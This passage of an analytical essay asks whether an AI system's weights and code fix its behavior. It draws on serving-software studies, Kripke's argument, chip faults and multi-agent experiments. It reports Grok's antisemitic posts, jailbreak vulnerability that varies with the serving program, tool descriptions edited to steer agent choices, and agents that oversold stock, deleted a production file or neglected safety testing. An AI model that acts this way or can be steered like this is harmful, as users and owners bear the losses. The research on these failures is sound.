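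So the 16.6 points came mainly from two defaults that users can change if they know about them. With Qwen3 30B, the six programs scored within a tenth of a point of each other. This is good evidence for a moderate version of the premise, that the same weights score about the same when the prompt and settings really match.

Even then, some differences remain. On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, one change to how LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens moved the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. The reference program always picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. LMDeploy's choice depended on the timing of parallel threads, although that timing doesn't explain the batch effects described earlier.

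The choice of program also affected safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that test whether a model can be made to give harmful replies, the DeepSeek model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points between programs. A developer who tests a model with one program and releases it with another may therefore get a misleading result. Researchers often don't report which program they used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves but shared no code, and only 36 percent of these named the program.

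### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and it replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". According to details quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was active for 16 hours. It brought back outdated instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts.

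If xAI is right, a change of instructions made an ordinary chatbot antisemitic overnight, with the same weights. The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" can only mean that xAI hadn't changed the model, not that the weights played no part, since a differently trained model might have refused to write such posts whatever its instructions.

The timing is also less clear than xAI's apology made it seem. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already updated Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. The offensive posts followed two changes of instructions within a few days, and xAI attributed them to the later one. Separating the effects of the two changes would take a test like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Code, removing one instruction at a time and measuring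 the result.

### What "code" would have to include

In these cases, weights and code fix a system's behavior only if "code" covers far more than the program that multiplies weights. The table lists the parts that mattered, with examples of when they changed.

| Part | Who controls it | Examples of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number format of the weights | The host | CompactifAI's compressed copy |
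| Serving software and compiler | The host and outside developers | Azure's update; Anthropic's new sampling code |
| Routing between servers | The host | August 5 and 29, 2025 |
| Default settings | The product's maker, though users can change some | March 4 and April 7, 2026 |
| Management of the context | The product's maker | March 26 and April 10, 2026 |
| Standing instructions | The product's maker | April 16 and 20, 2026; Grok on July 7, 2025 |

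One company may control most of these parts, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. With an open-weight model, different companies may train the weights, host them and build the product, while volunteers write some of the software in between. The parts also change quickly. Anthropic made six of the listed changes to Claude Code, counting reversals, in less than seven weeks.

If all of this counts as code, most of the cases are no longer counterexamples. On both March 3 and March 5, Claude Code's weights, settings and full context determined the probabilities of its next token, though one setting differed between the two dates. A few other inputs still affect behavior. The clock affected what Claude Code deleted, and the batch size affected whether approximate top-k failed. Traffic can also affect which server receives a request, even when the routing rule stays the same.

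But the code in this broad sense exists only for a short time. Li and colleagues build this into their definition of a hosted model, which includes the provider and the time of measurement as well as the version of the weights. In the notation used earlier, the function becomes

output = F(weights, code at time t, full context, further arguments)

A test measures the system with the code it was running at the time. Anyone who applies the result a month later is assuming that nothing important in the code has changed, which can't be inferred from the weights being the same.

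Anthropic's experience shows that a company's own tests can miss problems in the system the public uses. In 2025, its regular tests missed a decline in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In 2026, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made one of these problems, a deletion bug, harder to reproduce. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use exactly the version that the public uses, and to run quality tests continuously on the live system.

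Outsiders are in a worse position, because they often test a model through its API while the public uses a chat product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by studying ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study couldn't hold the weights fixed either, because providers don't generally reveal which model version produced a reply. O'Neill warns in *Grounded Inference* (2026) that a provider can update the serving methods, the routing or the weights without notice.

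Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home can avoid all of this by keeping the same file, program, settings and instructions, for years if they like. "Its weights and code" then refers to something definite that a tester can examine and a user can keep using. For hosted models, Pape and colleagues recommend that providers attach a "system fingerprint" to each reply, a label that changes whenever the serving system does. A fingerprint wouldn't prevent changes, but customers could use it to see when an old test result may no longer apply.

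## Must a physical machine do what its program says?

Even when the weights, program, settings and computer stay the same, an AI system's behavior still depends on the computer carrying out the program correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought people easily forget this about machines in general. Gandon (2019), in *Die Machine als Symbol ihrer Wirkungsweise*, quotes his remark that we talk as if a machine's parts could move in only one way. Wittgenstein then asks, "do we forget the possibility of their bending, breaking off, melting, and so on?"

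His explanation is that we use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a way of moving. From a drawing of a crank and a piston, anyone can work out where the piston will be after a quarter turn, much as they can work out that the 25th number in the series 1, 4, 9, 16 is 625. The answer is certain because the drawing leaves out the possibility that a real crank will bend or snap.

Gandon traces Wittgenstein's passage to kinematics, a branch of engineering that Franz Reuleaux developed in the nineteenth century. In kinematics, engineers treat the rigidity of a machine's parts as a rule instead of testing it. On Gandon's reading, Wittgenstein doesn't object to engineers reasoning this way, only to philosophers generalizing from it. A mathematician can likewise treat a trained network as a function with one value for each input, but to conclude that a server will produce that value, the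 mathematician also needs a claim about the server.

### The program and the device

The word "program" can refer to something abstract or something physical. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, gives the example of an addition program that carries a one at a certain step. A mechanical adder does this by turning a gear and an electronic adder by sending a pulse, so carrying a one can't be the same thing as either physical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* adds that an abstract machine cannot overheat or explode, but the device that runs it can. Turing called it a convenient fiction to treat even a device that is working properly as jumping between exact states.

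The philosopher Saul Kripke thought that Wittgenstein had this distinction in mind. Gandon doubts it, because Wittgenstein's examples are pins, sockets and cranks rather than computers. Kripke's own argument doesn't depend on who is right.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the theory that mental states resemble the states of a program and could in principle run on different hardware. He published only a short version, in a long footnote to a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Burgess reconstructs the rest from the transcript of a 1984 lecture. The argument has five steps:

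1. Every physical machine is finite. A device with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives the digits one pair at a time, because it only has to remember what to carry. No such device can multiply numbers of any length.
2. Every physical machine sometimes fails, and eventually it breaks down for good. Even a perfect program for multiplication therefore won't make a real device give the right product every time.
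3. The outputs that a machine actually gives fit many different functions. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product of two numbers below some limit N, and zero otherwise. Suppose N is so large that it has more digits than the visible universe has particles. No calculator could ever store all the digits of such a number, so every product a calculator ever displays will fit both functions.
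4. One might reply that the calculator multiplies because it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and that depends on which program the machine is supposed to run.
5. The designer's intentions settle which program that is. The physics of the machine doesn't.

An example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose a calculator answers 7 × 8 with 56 when its chip is cool and with 54 when the chip overheats. If it was designed to multiply, it malfunctions when hot. But a designer might have wanted a device that multiplies when cool and subtracts 2 from the product when hot. For that designer the calculator works perfectly, and an answer of 56 from a hot chip would be a malfunction. Kripke makes the same point about a designer who means to exploit melting wires: "a machine that is malfunctioning for me is behaving perfectly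 for him."

Burgess considers this the most important point in Kripke's discussion. "Is malfunctioning" relates an object to a program, although it looks like a description of the object alone. Once someone names the program, whether the calculator is malfunctioning may well be a physical question, but physics can't determine which program to name.

People rarely notice this because the computers they know have designers. Kripke contrasts these computers with an object that fell from the sky. His argument causes the most trouble for theories about brains, which have no human designer, and less for AI systems, which have many. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (Buechner, 2018) extends the argument to ordinary computers. It raises the question of which user gets to stipulate a computer's function but doesn't try to answer it. With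 an open-weight model, that user could be the company that trained it, the host that serves it or the volunteers who wrote the serving software.

Designers' intentions may not be definite enough either. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, retells Kripke's example of someone who has never added numbers as high as 57 and now has to calculate 68 + 57. The person's earlier sums fit addition, which gives 125, but they also fit "quus", a function that matches addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 here. Kripke's skeptic claims that nothing in the person's past behavior or thoughts shows which function they meant by "plus". One answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that designers show what they mean through how they use a definition. They write it down, check the device against it and cite it to justify their verdict.

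### Can physics pick out the program?

Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, defends Kripke by describing a circularity. We have to set a machine's breakdowns aside to know which function it computes, but we can't identify the breakdowns without already knowing the function.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that one can avoid the circle with a very minor addition to the standard account of what it is for a physical system to compute a function. The addition might, for example, state the normal operating conditions in purely physical terms. For the calculator, these could be a chip temperature below 85 degrees, a steady voltage and an intact circuit. The calculator answers 7 × 8 with 56 in those conditions, which are specified without reference to multiplication.

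Someone on Buechner's side can ask why temperatures below 85 degrees count as normal and those above 90 do not, since physics does not settle the choice. But for any range chosen, there is a definite fact about what the calculator does within it, and engineers usually need no more than that. Nultiplication is a harder case because no real calculator, at any temperature, has room for the digits of a number as large as N. To say what the calculator would do with such a number, one has to imagine adding memory, which could be connected so that the calculator computes either multiplication or nultiplication.

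Matching a device's physical states to a program's states is too weak a test of whether the device runs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that colored stones arranged like a program's table of steps would pass. Some philosophers therefore also require that the device would have gone through the right steps from other starting points. This excludes the stones, but the test again depends on what the device would do, and that includes breaking down.

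Other replies appeal to something outside the machine. Multiplication is simpler than nultiplication, so perhaps the calculator computes the simplest function that fits its outputs. Kripke objected that nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess describes a version based on the work of David Lewis, in which some functions are more natural than others whatever people think, as a crystal has planes along which it tends to split. Burgess finds this incredible but offers no argument against it. *Computational Implementation* (2016) rejects the demand to define "this device realizes that program" and treats it as a basic concept, since most concepts of interest to philosophers can't be defined without circularity.

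The first step of Kripke's argument doesn't apply to a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context. Such a model has finitely many possible inputs, so it doesn't need the unlimited memory that multiplying arbitrarily large numbers requires. But the model can still break down, and there is still the question of which program determines what counts as a breakdown.

### What a proof about a program proves

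Computer scientists argued about a similar gap in the late 1980s. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a statement of what the program should do. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the practice to Turing and John von Neumann, who each proved a small program correct. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare called programming "an exact science", because one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

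The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that expecting a proof to guarantee a computer's behavior confuses algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so one can prove theorems about it. A running program is part of a causal system, and people can learn how such a system behaves only from experience. A proof that a sorting algorithm puts every list in order therefore doesn't prove that a particular laptop will do so. Fetzer concluded that a complete guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

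In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare's account did, and that he himself opposed only the false belief in such guarantees, not verification. Hoare's 1969 paper supports both sides to some extent, because Hoare also wrote that confidence in a verified program is "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

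Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports two calmer answers. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter, and that Fetzer's reasoning would also rule out physical science. Dobson and Randell said that a proof is evidence that a program will run correctly, but not the reason it does. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, later replied that some proofs about real programs are trivially possible, because every program meets a specification that is true whatever happens. This refutes the claim that all verification is impossible, but such a specification has no practical use.

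Barwise's answer is the most convincing. Theorems about programs are theorems about a mathematical model of a computer, and they apply to a real computer as far as the model fits it. All applied mathematics works this way, and computers are easier to model than most things because people built them. Treating the model and the machine as identical is a mistake that Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification. The proof behind Vosti, the serving system described earlier, applies to a real server only if the compiler and the chip work as the proof assumes, and only tests can support that assumption.

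### Which arithmetic defines the function?

Whether a chip has made an error in running a neural network also depends on the order in which the program adds numbers. In the earlier example of adding 1000, 4 and 4 with three significant digits, one order gave 1000 and another gave 1010, while the exact sum is 1008. A chip that returns 1000 is working correctly if the program adds from left to right, but it is faulty if the program adds the two 4s first. Like the list of three numbers, a file of weights doesn't specify the order of addition, so it doesn't determine which result is correct.

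One candidate for the standard is exact arithmetic with real numbers. It defines a single function and favors no manufacturer, but no machine computes that function exactly. Turning logits into probabilities requires exponentials, and exp(1) = 2.71828… has infinitely many digits. By this standard, practically every forward pass on every chip is slightly wrong. The exact function also differs from the one the developer trained and tested, which used rounded numbers.

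A developer could instead specify a number format, a set of kernels and an order of addition. Someone has to choose that standard, but a healthy chip can then match it to the last bit. A third option is to accept any result within a tolerance. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta trains the same models on NVIDIA and AMD chips, with a difference in training loss (the measure of error that training reduces) of at most 0.3 percent. A tolerance permits many slightly different functions, so when two tokens have nearly equal scores, two chips may produce different tokens without either being faulty.

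Engineers who look for defective chips have to make this choice explicitly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 GPUs at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, that miscalculated without reporting an error. To identify such a chip, the researchers repeat its work on a healthy one with the same data, kernels, random seeds and order of addition. They call the healthy chip's result the "golden reference" and treat any difference from it, even in one bit, as a hardware fault.

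Engineers need to know the intended computation to identify a fault, because the size of a deviation doesn't reveal its cause. In one test, moving a training job between 64 and 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Engineers could tell that only the smaller change was a fault by referring to the intended computation, which supports Kripke. But once they had specified that computation, they could find the faulty chip by measurement, without consulting anyone's intentions.

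Whether a chip counts as defective can depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four of the defective GPUs. All four failed in at least one 32-bit or 64-bit format but gave correct results in bfloat16 and float16. A server that multiplied only in 16 bits might never expose the fault. The 2025 fault at Anthropic was in the compiler rather than the chip, and a chip can execute every compiled instruction correctly and still not do what the programmers meant.

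### How often chips fail silently

Engineers call an undetected miscalculation silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that used to be the main concern. Whether a fault appears can depend on the data, the voltage, the temperature and the age of the chip. Only a quarter of the faults that Zheng and colleagues tracked appeared in tests before the chips went into service, and 40 percent appeared after about a year.

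Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored training jobs at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, and only three of the incidents caused a visible failure such as a crash or an impossible value. At that rate of one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, a single chip would run for about 220 years between incidents, but a job on 10,000 chips would have one roughly every eight days. The paper also cites a Meta training run on 16,000 GPUs, which hardware failures interrupted every 2.78 hours. Silent errors accounted for about 1.4 percent of those interruptions, or again about one every eight days. The true rates are probably higher, because errors that escape every check aren't counted.

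Because of these faults, behavior can vary even when every input discussed so far stays the same. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and one run gave a different result. Some of the chips that Zheng and colleagues studied gave a wrong result every time they repeated the same work, while others did so about once in 100 million repetitions. On two chips, adding software to monitor the calculation made errors less frequent. The chip's physical condition is therefore another argument of the function F, and a record of the software and its inputs does not include it. The errors need not involve physical chance, since tiny differences in temperature or voltage might explain them.

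A defender of the determinacy premise can reply that a broken chip isn't running the program, so its output isn't a counterexample. This is consistent, but it turns the premise into a claim about what the system *should* output, which broken chips can't disprove. Predicting what the system *will* output also requires assuming that the chip is working, which is a claim about a physical object.

For a single reply, that claim is very likely to be true. If the rate Lei and colleagues measured during training also applied to servers, a reply that kept one chip busy for a minute would have about a 1 in 117 million chance of coinciding with a detected incident. The batch effects described earlier are far more common.

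The risk is uneven, however. All the incidents Lei and colleagues confirmed came from lasting defects. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the same memory fault returned a month later. Most users will never receive a reply from a defective chip, but those who do may get wrong results repeatedly until someone finds the defect. Meta warns that one fault in a public-facing system can affect thousands of people and let through output that the system's privacy rules should have blocked.

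## When a system uses tools and deals with other people, what settles what it does?

Many AI systems now search the web, run programs, edit files and write to people, and the results and replies become part of their input. Even if the hardware works perfectly and the operator fixes the random seed, such a system's tenth action can depend on the result of its ninth.

### The agent loop

An agent is a model running in a loop with its surroundings. The model reads the context and writes an action, such as a command to open a web page. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next action, until it stops calling tools or reaches a limit. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) describes a harness in which messages also drive the loop, so an idle agent resumes work when another agent writes to it.

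An agent's policy, as defined earlier, is its rule for choosing the next action after every possible history. The history is everything the agent has read and done so far, including any memories it has loaded from earlier sessions. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write the loop in symbols. A simplified version has three lines:

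aₜ = π(hₜ)

(oₜ, wₜ₊₁) = E(wₜ, aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by aₜ and oₜ

The policy π turns the history hₜ into an action aₜ. The environment E takes that action and the current state of the world wₜ, and returns an observation oₜ and a new state of the world. The history then grows to include the action and the observation. The weights and code determine π, but not E or the world's starting state.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent finds a large old file and asks a backup tool whether a copy exists. Its policy might be:

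| Reply from the backup tool | Next action |
|---|---|
| A copy exists | Delete the file |
| No copy exists | Ask the owner |
| No reply | Try again |

This policy is deterministic, but the agent may still delete a file on Monday and write to the file's owner on Tuesday, with the same weights, code and prompt, because the tool returned a different result.

If a system takes 20 actions and each can have three results, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible paths. A deterministic policy specifies the action at every point along these paths, which means an action for each of 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁹, or about 1.7 billion, different histories. A single run passes through 20 of those histories, and the policy doesn't determine which 20.

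### Is the path the world's doing?

Someone who believes that weights and code fix behavior may not find this persuasive. A chess program that always answers the same position with the same move will still play different games against different opponents, and few people would say its behavior is unsettled for that reason. On this view, a system's behavior is its policy, the rule that determines how it responds to each situation, and differences in the sequence of actions it takes come from its surroundings.

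This reply has considerable merit. Developers can change the policy by training, and two copies of an agent share the same policy. It can also be fairly steady in practice. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents reliably chose the same tools in the same order. The details they passed to those tools varied, but this variation was not significantly related to whether they succeeded.

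But the agent also affects the path, because in the second line of the loop, the world's response depends on the agent's action. After the agent deletes the file, every later search of the disk will reflect the deletion.

An agent's own output also becomes part of its input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. In models that do, an early error makes later errors more likely, even if the task gets no harder.

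Many of the questions people ask about an agent also concern the path it took in a particular run. An agent can delete a file on Monday and not on Tuesday, although its policy is the same on both days. If it deleted the file because the backup tool gave a wrong reply, the owner has still lost the file, even though the policy would have sent an email if the reply had been correct.

Retreating from actions to their probabilities doesn't help here as much as it did with random sampling. The probability of a whole path is a product of two groups of factors:

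P(path) = [P(a₁) × P(a₂) × …] × [P(o₁) × P(o₂) × …]

Each factor is the probability of one action or observation given everything before it. The policy determines the action probabilities, and the world determines the observation probabilities. Suppose the backup tool finds a copy of 90 percent of old files at one company and 10 percent at another. The same deterministic policy will delete about 90 percent of the old files it checks at the first company and 10 percent at the second, so a forecast for one company based on a test at the other would be badly wrong.

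So the policy reply is right about the policy, and it gives the determinacy premise a defensible meaning. But it doesn't support the claim people usually have in mind, that everything the system will *do* is already settled.

### The same task ten times over

A system can take different paths on the same task, even from the same starting conditions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects. They ran each combination of three open-weight models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times on every problem, for 60,000 runs in all.

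Across ten identical runs, the best and worst differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of problems solved, depending on the combination. Scores still varied at temperature zero, ranging from 19.8 to 25.2 percent with Qwen3-32B in one of the harnesses. Results on individual problems varied much more than the totals. DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model trained for programming, solved 34.4 percent of problems on an average attempt in that harness. It would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times.

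In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B was asked to change a class called Paginator in Django, a widely used web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, saw more of the code and solved the problem.

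The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and in a chat the difference might not have mattered. In the agent loop, it led to different commands, which returned different text, which led to different edits. The first difference presumably came from rounding, as in the earlier greedy decoding experiments. The models here are well behind the leading agents of late 2026, whose results may not spread as widely or may spread more.

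Results are similar for other kinds of task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models answer 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. Ten runs on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. When an agent followed at most two different sequences, its answers were right 82 to 87 percent of the time, compared with only 41 to 65 percent when it followed four or more. Variation between runs is therefore a useful warning sign, although it doesn't show which run is right.

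In runs on live websites, Aghzal and colleagues removed an agent's chosen action from its list of options, forcing it to do something else. They wanted to compare the model's internal activity in matched pairs of runs, but after a single step, the altered and original runs had diverged too much to compare.

An agent can take different steps on different runs and still reach the same outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates outcome consistency (whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail) from trajectory consistency (whether they take similar steps). The steps may not matter to a customer who only wants a working program, but they matter to an auditor who has to check that an agent never opened a confidential folder.

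### Changing what the agent sees

Researchers have also deliberately changed the agent's environment while keeping the model the same. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery store. Each agent chose one product in each of six categories, for a total of 21,600 choices. For each choice, the researchers picked one of two products as the target, alternating between them so that agents would choose the target half the time if nothing pushed them toward it.

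| What the page showed | Target chosen, no reasoning | Target chosen, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | about 50% | about 50% |
| Target already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Note that other shoppers preferred the target | 96% | 98% |

On average, more reasoning made agents slightly less likely to accept the preselected product and slightly more likely to follow other shoppers, but the effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent without reasoning.

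A product's position on the page can affect an agent's choice as much as its description. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three older models a page of eight products and shuffled their positions, prices, ratings and labels. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. An "Overall Pick" label raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to between 20 and 43 percent, depending on the model. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

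A tool's description can affect whether an agent uses it. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B with two identical tools. Adding a sentence to one tool's description, claiming that it was the most effective and should be called whenever possible, made both models use it more than seven times as often as the other. A combination of edits raised this to more than eleven times.

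These results partly support the policy reply, because the agents responded to the pages in very regular ways, and this regularity is a property of the models. But whoever lays out the page can use that regularity to decide what the agent buys. Even a shopper who knew the weights perfectly would need to see the page to predict the purchase, and the shop can change the page at any time.

### The same model in company

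When a system works with other agents, each agent's actions become part of the others' input. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one project manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

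The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27. Even with no false alarms, that would cost (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient. Whether the program favored catching cases or limiting cost therefore showed how the agents had weighed the two goals.

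In about 30 runs of each setup, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the team's programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's. The share caught was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 lower with Sonnet 4.6. A small gap on this task did not predict a small gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. The order reversed there, with Mythos Preview showing the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models showing gaps of 12 to 17 points.

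Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the finished program or to repair a harm they noticed. In a statistical analysis, testing the whole program, noticing harm and trying to fix it together accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled these behaviors from the transcripts, and its instructions included each run's final score, which could have biased the labels. The explanation also worked less well for the news task. Still, it is consistent with the most reliable remedy, which was to make one programmer explicitly responsible for safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. With both changes, the team did about as well as a single agent on the sepsis task.

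Working with other agents was not the only change, so it can't be assumed to explain the whole difference in behavior. Each programmer in the team also had a narrower assignment than the single agent, so its context differed from the first step. One policy can produce both results, because a policy covers both kinds of history. Testing the model on its own therefore doesn't show how it will behave in a team, where the same policy goes through a different history.

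In Srinivasan's teams, all the agents worked toward the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each. In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

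| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. But teams do not always do worse than a single agent. In a set of scenarios about scheduling urgent patients at a clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5 percent of the time, and 95.3 percent when given extra instructions to book urgent cases the same day and follow up on what they heard. A single Opus 5 agent without those instructions succeeded 84.3 percent of the time.

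What a system does can also depend on timing. In another group of scenarios, several people's agents arranged a shared meal or trip, and one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in context before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, because it sometimes ordered while messages were still waiting. The final order met the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when the agent had it in context, and 19 to 36 percent when it did not.

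Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed team episodes. With nothing changed, agents honored the request in 45.5 percent of the Opus 5 reruns and 30.3 percent of the Sonnet 5 reruns, so the models, instructions and scenario evidently had not made the failure inevitable. When the platform blocked agents from ordering until they had read their messages, the figures rose to 73.1 and 62.3 percent, even though the models were the same.

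A group's result can change even when each member's odds stay the same. Two agents might share two servers, A and B, each with room for one request. Both agents use A if the number in their prompt is even and B if it is odd. If a coordinator sends them the same random number, they collide every time. If each gets an independent random number, they collide only half the time. Each agent uses A half the time in both cases, so nobody could tell which arrangement was in use by watching one agent.

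*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with groups of nine agents. The experiment used the same set of random numbers twice, first giving all nine agents in a group the same number and then giving them different ones. Two of the models chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but their groups completed markedly different amounts of work. Predicting what a group will do therefore requires knowing which inputs the agents share, in addition to each agent's policy and how often it makes each choice.

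### Does interaction go beyond algorithms?

In 1997, the computer scientist Peter Wegner made the more radical claim that "interaction machines", which take in new input while they work, can do things that no algorithm can. An airline booking system, for example, receives requests all day, and some of them depend on its earlier answers. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gets all its input on a tape before it starts. Wegner argued that a finite tape can't hold an interaction machine's input, because someone outside the machine can always add more.

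Wegner gave the example of a person who knows nothing about chess and plays two masters at once. This person can win half the games by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. A machine that only repeats its input could do the same, and Wegner took this as evidence that interaction makes even a trivial machine more powerful than a Turing machine.

*Feedback on Wegner Paper*, course notes from the University of Edinburgh, finds a fault in each of Wegner's arguments but grants that there is a good idea behind them. Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation?*, dispute a later version of the claim by Wegner and Eberbach. The critics' basic answer is that a function can take its input bit by bit. At each step the history is finite, and an ordinary computer can calculate the next action from it, then wait for more input. In the chess example, the person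 copying moves calculates nothing, because all the skill comes from the two masters.

What counts as interaction also depends partly on where one draws the boundary. If one models only the booking system, its customers are a source of outside input. Adding the customers to the model turns the same events into several processes running side by side, with no outside input.

The critics are right about computing power. An agent calculates each action with the same sums and products as a chatbot, however many people it deals with. But they also grant that input keeps arriving during the run from people and machines the program doesn't control, which is the part of Wegner's idea that matters for the determinacy premise. In the notation used earlier, interaction adds arguments to F without making F harder to compute. Turing's example of a wheel with a lever already included this kind of outside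 input.

### What a recording can settle

Once a run is over, engineers can know all the replies that the world gave, provided that they recorded them. This makes it possible to reconstruct the path even when neither the model nor its tools would behave the same way again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for doing so with a group of agents:

1. The task, the starting state, the code and the settings stay the same.
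2. The software between the recorded events is deterministic.
3. The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the run.
4. During the replay, the software checks that each recorded reply belongs to the request it is answering.

The live model doesn't have to be deterministic, because the replay uses its recorded responses instead of generating them again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes the same approach, recording the model's output among other things.

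Replaying everything shows what happened, but it can't test a repair. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) therefore lets engineers rerun part of the recorded path with new code. In one of its six test incidents, an agent received a request to sell about $1,000 of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The system supplies the model's recorded instruction to sell 1,000 shares and runs a corrected trading tool live. If the corrected tool refuses the order, the repair works for that instruction. In another incident, a production file was deleted, and the repair adds a check before deletion.

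Full replays of the six incidents gave identical results 20 times out of 20, without calling a model. Chawla and Koul used simple simulated models that always gave the same output, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. They also note that if a developer forgets to mark a call for recording, it runs live during the replay and may return something new. The same can happen when a step reads a clock or a database and the read isn't recorded.

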